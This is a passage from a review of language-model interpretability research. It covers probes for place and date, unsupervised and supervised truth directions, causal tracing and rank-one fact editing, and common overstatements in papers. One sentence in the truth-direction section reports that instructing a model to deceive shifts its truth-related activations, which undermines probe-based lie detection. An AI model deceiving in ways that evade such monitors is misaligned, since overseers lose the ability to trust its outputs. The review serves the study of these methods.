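Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the activations that Llama-2 models compute for the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes predicted locations and dates for names they had not been trained on. For places around the world, the *R*² in the largest model was about 0.9. In the first version of the abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "literal world models". In a later version, they wrote that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

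One of their tests shows why the second wording is safer. When they left a whole country out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to place that country's cities in roughly the right direction from other places but in the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

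Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that a correlation with location is not a model of the world. Texts mention nearby cities together, so word statistics alone should reveal some geography, as the *Dead Salmons* probes of a small Pythia model's word embeddings suggest.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that finding a correspondence between a model's activations and the world doesn't establish that the activations represent the world. Suppose the order of a model's activations along some direction matches the order of events in history. Such correspondences are easy to find and may be coincidences. The activations may also match something else with the same structure, such as a pattern in how people write about those events, and that pattern may be what explains the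 model's behaviour. On the account Williams considers, the activations represent the events only if the model exploits the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. He considers it possible that language models do this.

Some researchers have intervened on language models to test whether they use information about space and time. In an experiment in the later version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, setting a single "time neuron" to different values changed the decade the model gave for a work's release. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on spatial information in two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which affected how well they predicted words and performed a task that required geography.

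These experiments make it more likely that language models use some of this information, but they don't show that Llama-2 uses a map whenever it answers a question about a place. A more demanding test would change a city's decoded position and check whether the model's answers about the city's distance from other cities, time zone and neighbours all changed to match. The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still listed the result as evidence for world models in 2026, but described it only as decodable information.

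### Truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements without telling the probe which were true. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A linear probe assigned each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋, and they trained it to minimise

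(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second stops the probe from outputting ½ every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while ½ and ½ give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues presented it as a first step towards finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say".

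But features other than truth can also satisfy the formula. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" after every "banana", and do the reverse after every "shed". Its loss would be zero, although it would have learned nothing about the answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can do this with any yes-or-no feature of the questions. In their experiments, they added irrelevant words or the opinion of a fictional character to the prompts, and the method often found those features and missed the correct answer. They concluded that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent.

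In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and a probe trained with labels. Both failed to generalise in simple ways, such as from ordinary statements to negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that more labels would not solve the problem, because a probe can always learn some other property that coincides with truth in its training data. They did not conclude that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein later co-wrote *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which argues that language models have internal representations of the world.

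*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) concluded that sufficiently large models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements", and provided causal evidence. Marks and Tegmark asked Llama models to label simple statements as true or false, and moved the models' activations along a direction found from other true and false statements. The models then tended to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements had a larger effect than the direction from a logistic regression, even when probes using the two directions had similar accuracy.

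Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for why truth probes can fail on negated statements. They found a second direction that also separates true from false statements, but reverses when the statement contains a negation. Let *t* be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let *n* be +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose a model's activations contain both *t* and *t* × *n*. The two are equal on ordinary statements, so a probe trained only on those might use their sum. On negated statements they cancel, and the probe does no better than chance. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe pick out *t*.

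In 2026, *Decodability is Not Causality* used Bürger and colleagues' method to find the truth direction that affected Gemma's answers. When the researchers chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing features that both the probe and the model were sensitive to changed 12.2% of answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, a smaller gap than in the main experiment. The paper also cites Long and colleagues, who showed that telling a model to deceive changes its truth-related activations, which is a problem for using those activations to detect lying.

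There is good evidence that some models use a truth-related direction when asked to judge whether simple statements are true. There is much less evidence that they use it when writing ordinary text, or that the direction tracks what a model "believes" when that differs from what people generally accept.

### Where facts are stored

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, claimed that a model's factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". They used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" much less likely, and restored one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, restoring multi-layer perceptron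 activations in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

To test whether these perceptrons store the fact, Meng and colleagues edited them. Suppose a perceptron's activation for the Space Needle is *k*, and its output weights *W* turn this into *Wk*. To make the output a new value *v*, one that leads to "Paris", for example, one can change the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

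Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The edit is rank-one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Their actual formula also accounts for the activations for other subjects, to disturb other facts less. The edits worked, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle perceptrons help store facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the best layer to edit was not the one where tracing located the fact. They could change a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little effect, and the tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

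Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen. Their three-unit network has hidden units (*x*, 0, *x*) and output weights of 0, 2 and 1, and the first two units can stand for a perceptron that the signal bypasses. Changing the weight on *h*₁ from 0 to 4 makes the output for *x* = 1 equal to 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 5, even though the first two units contributed nothing to the original answer. This edit also changes the answer for every other non-zero *x*, but a real perceptron has thousands of units, so an edit can single out the pattern for one subject.

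The connection with patching is exact for a single input. If a patch adds *c* times a direction *d* to the perceptron's activation *h*, then the edit

*W*′ = *W* + *c*(*Wd*)*h*ᵀ / (*h*ᵀ*h*)

has the same effect on the output, since *W*′*h* = *W*(*h* + *cd*). So wherever patching can work through a dormant pathway, an edit can too. Makelov and colleagues expect such pathways in many perceptrons that sit between communicating components, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit so many layers.

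In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the methods used to edit facts in a model could also change how it handles certain points of grammar, so a successful edit is not specific to facts. They call the idea that perceptron weights store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification".

Causal tracing still shows that restoring certain states is enough to recover many answers, and rank-one edits still change answers. Neither result shows that a fact is located in the edited weights, but some researchers still treat this idea as background knowledge. In 2025, for example, Li and Subramani cited earlier work for the view that perceptrons store knowledge learned in training.

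### Recurring slips in wording

The most common error is to show that a model encodes information and then claim that the model uses it. Tenney and colleagues measured where probes could read grammatical information, but in their abstract they called those regions "responsible" for steps of processing. Loose vocabulary makes this error easy. Belinkov found that researchers described a probe's success with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them, and that some assumed a linear probe reveals the features a model uses. Some made the opposite mistake and took a probe's failure to mean that the information was absent. The claim that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear came from a similar inference, since linear probes had failed only with one choice of labels.

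Another mistake is to treat successful steering or editing as evidence of what a model does normally. Meng and colleagues did this when they inferred where a fact was stored from where they could change it. More recently, Li and Subramani say they used steering to "validate the functional importance" of information about inflection. They added vectors to the activations and measured the change in their own classifiers' predictions. They acknowledge in their limitations that they did not measure the effect on the models' outputs. A vector that moves an activation across a classifier's boundary will change the classifier's answer even if the model ignores that direction.

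Researchers also generalise from one task to many. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues write that removing early magnets "devastates syntactic tasks", with accuracy falling below 10%. They tested one syntactic task, and accuracy fell that low only at the first layer; at the third it was 43%. Their conclusion refers more carefully to "a chosen syntactic task". Researchers overgeneralise in the same way when they treat Othello-GPT's use of the board as an account of how it predicts every move, or treat an effect on "true" and "false" labels as evidence of what a model believes.
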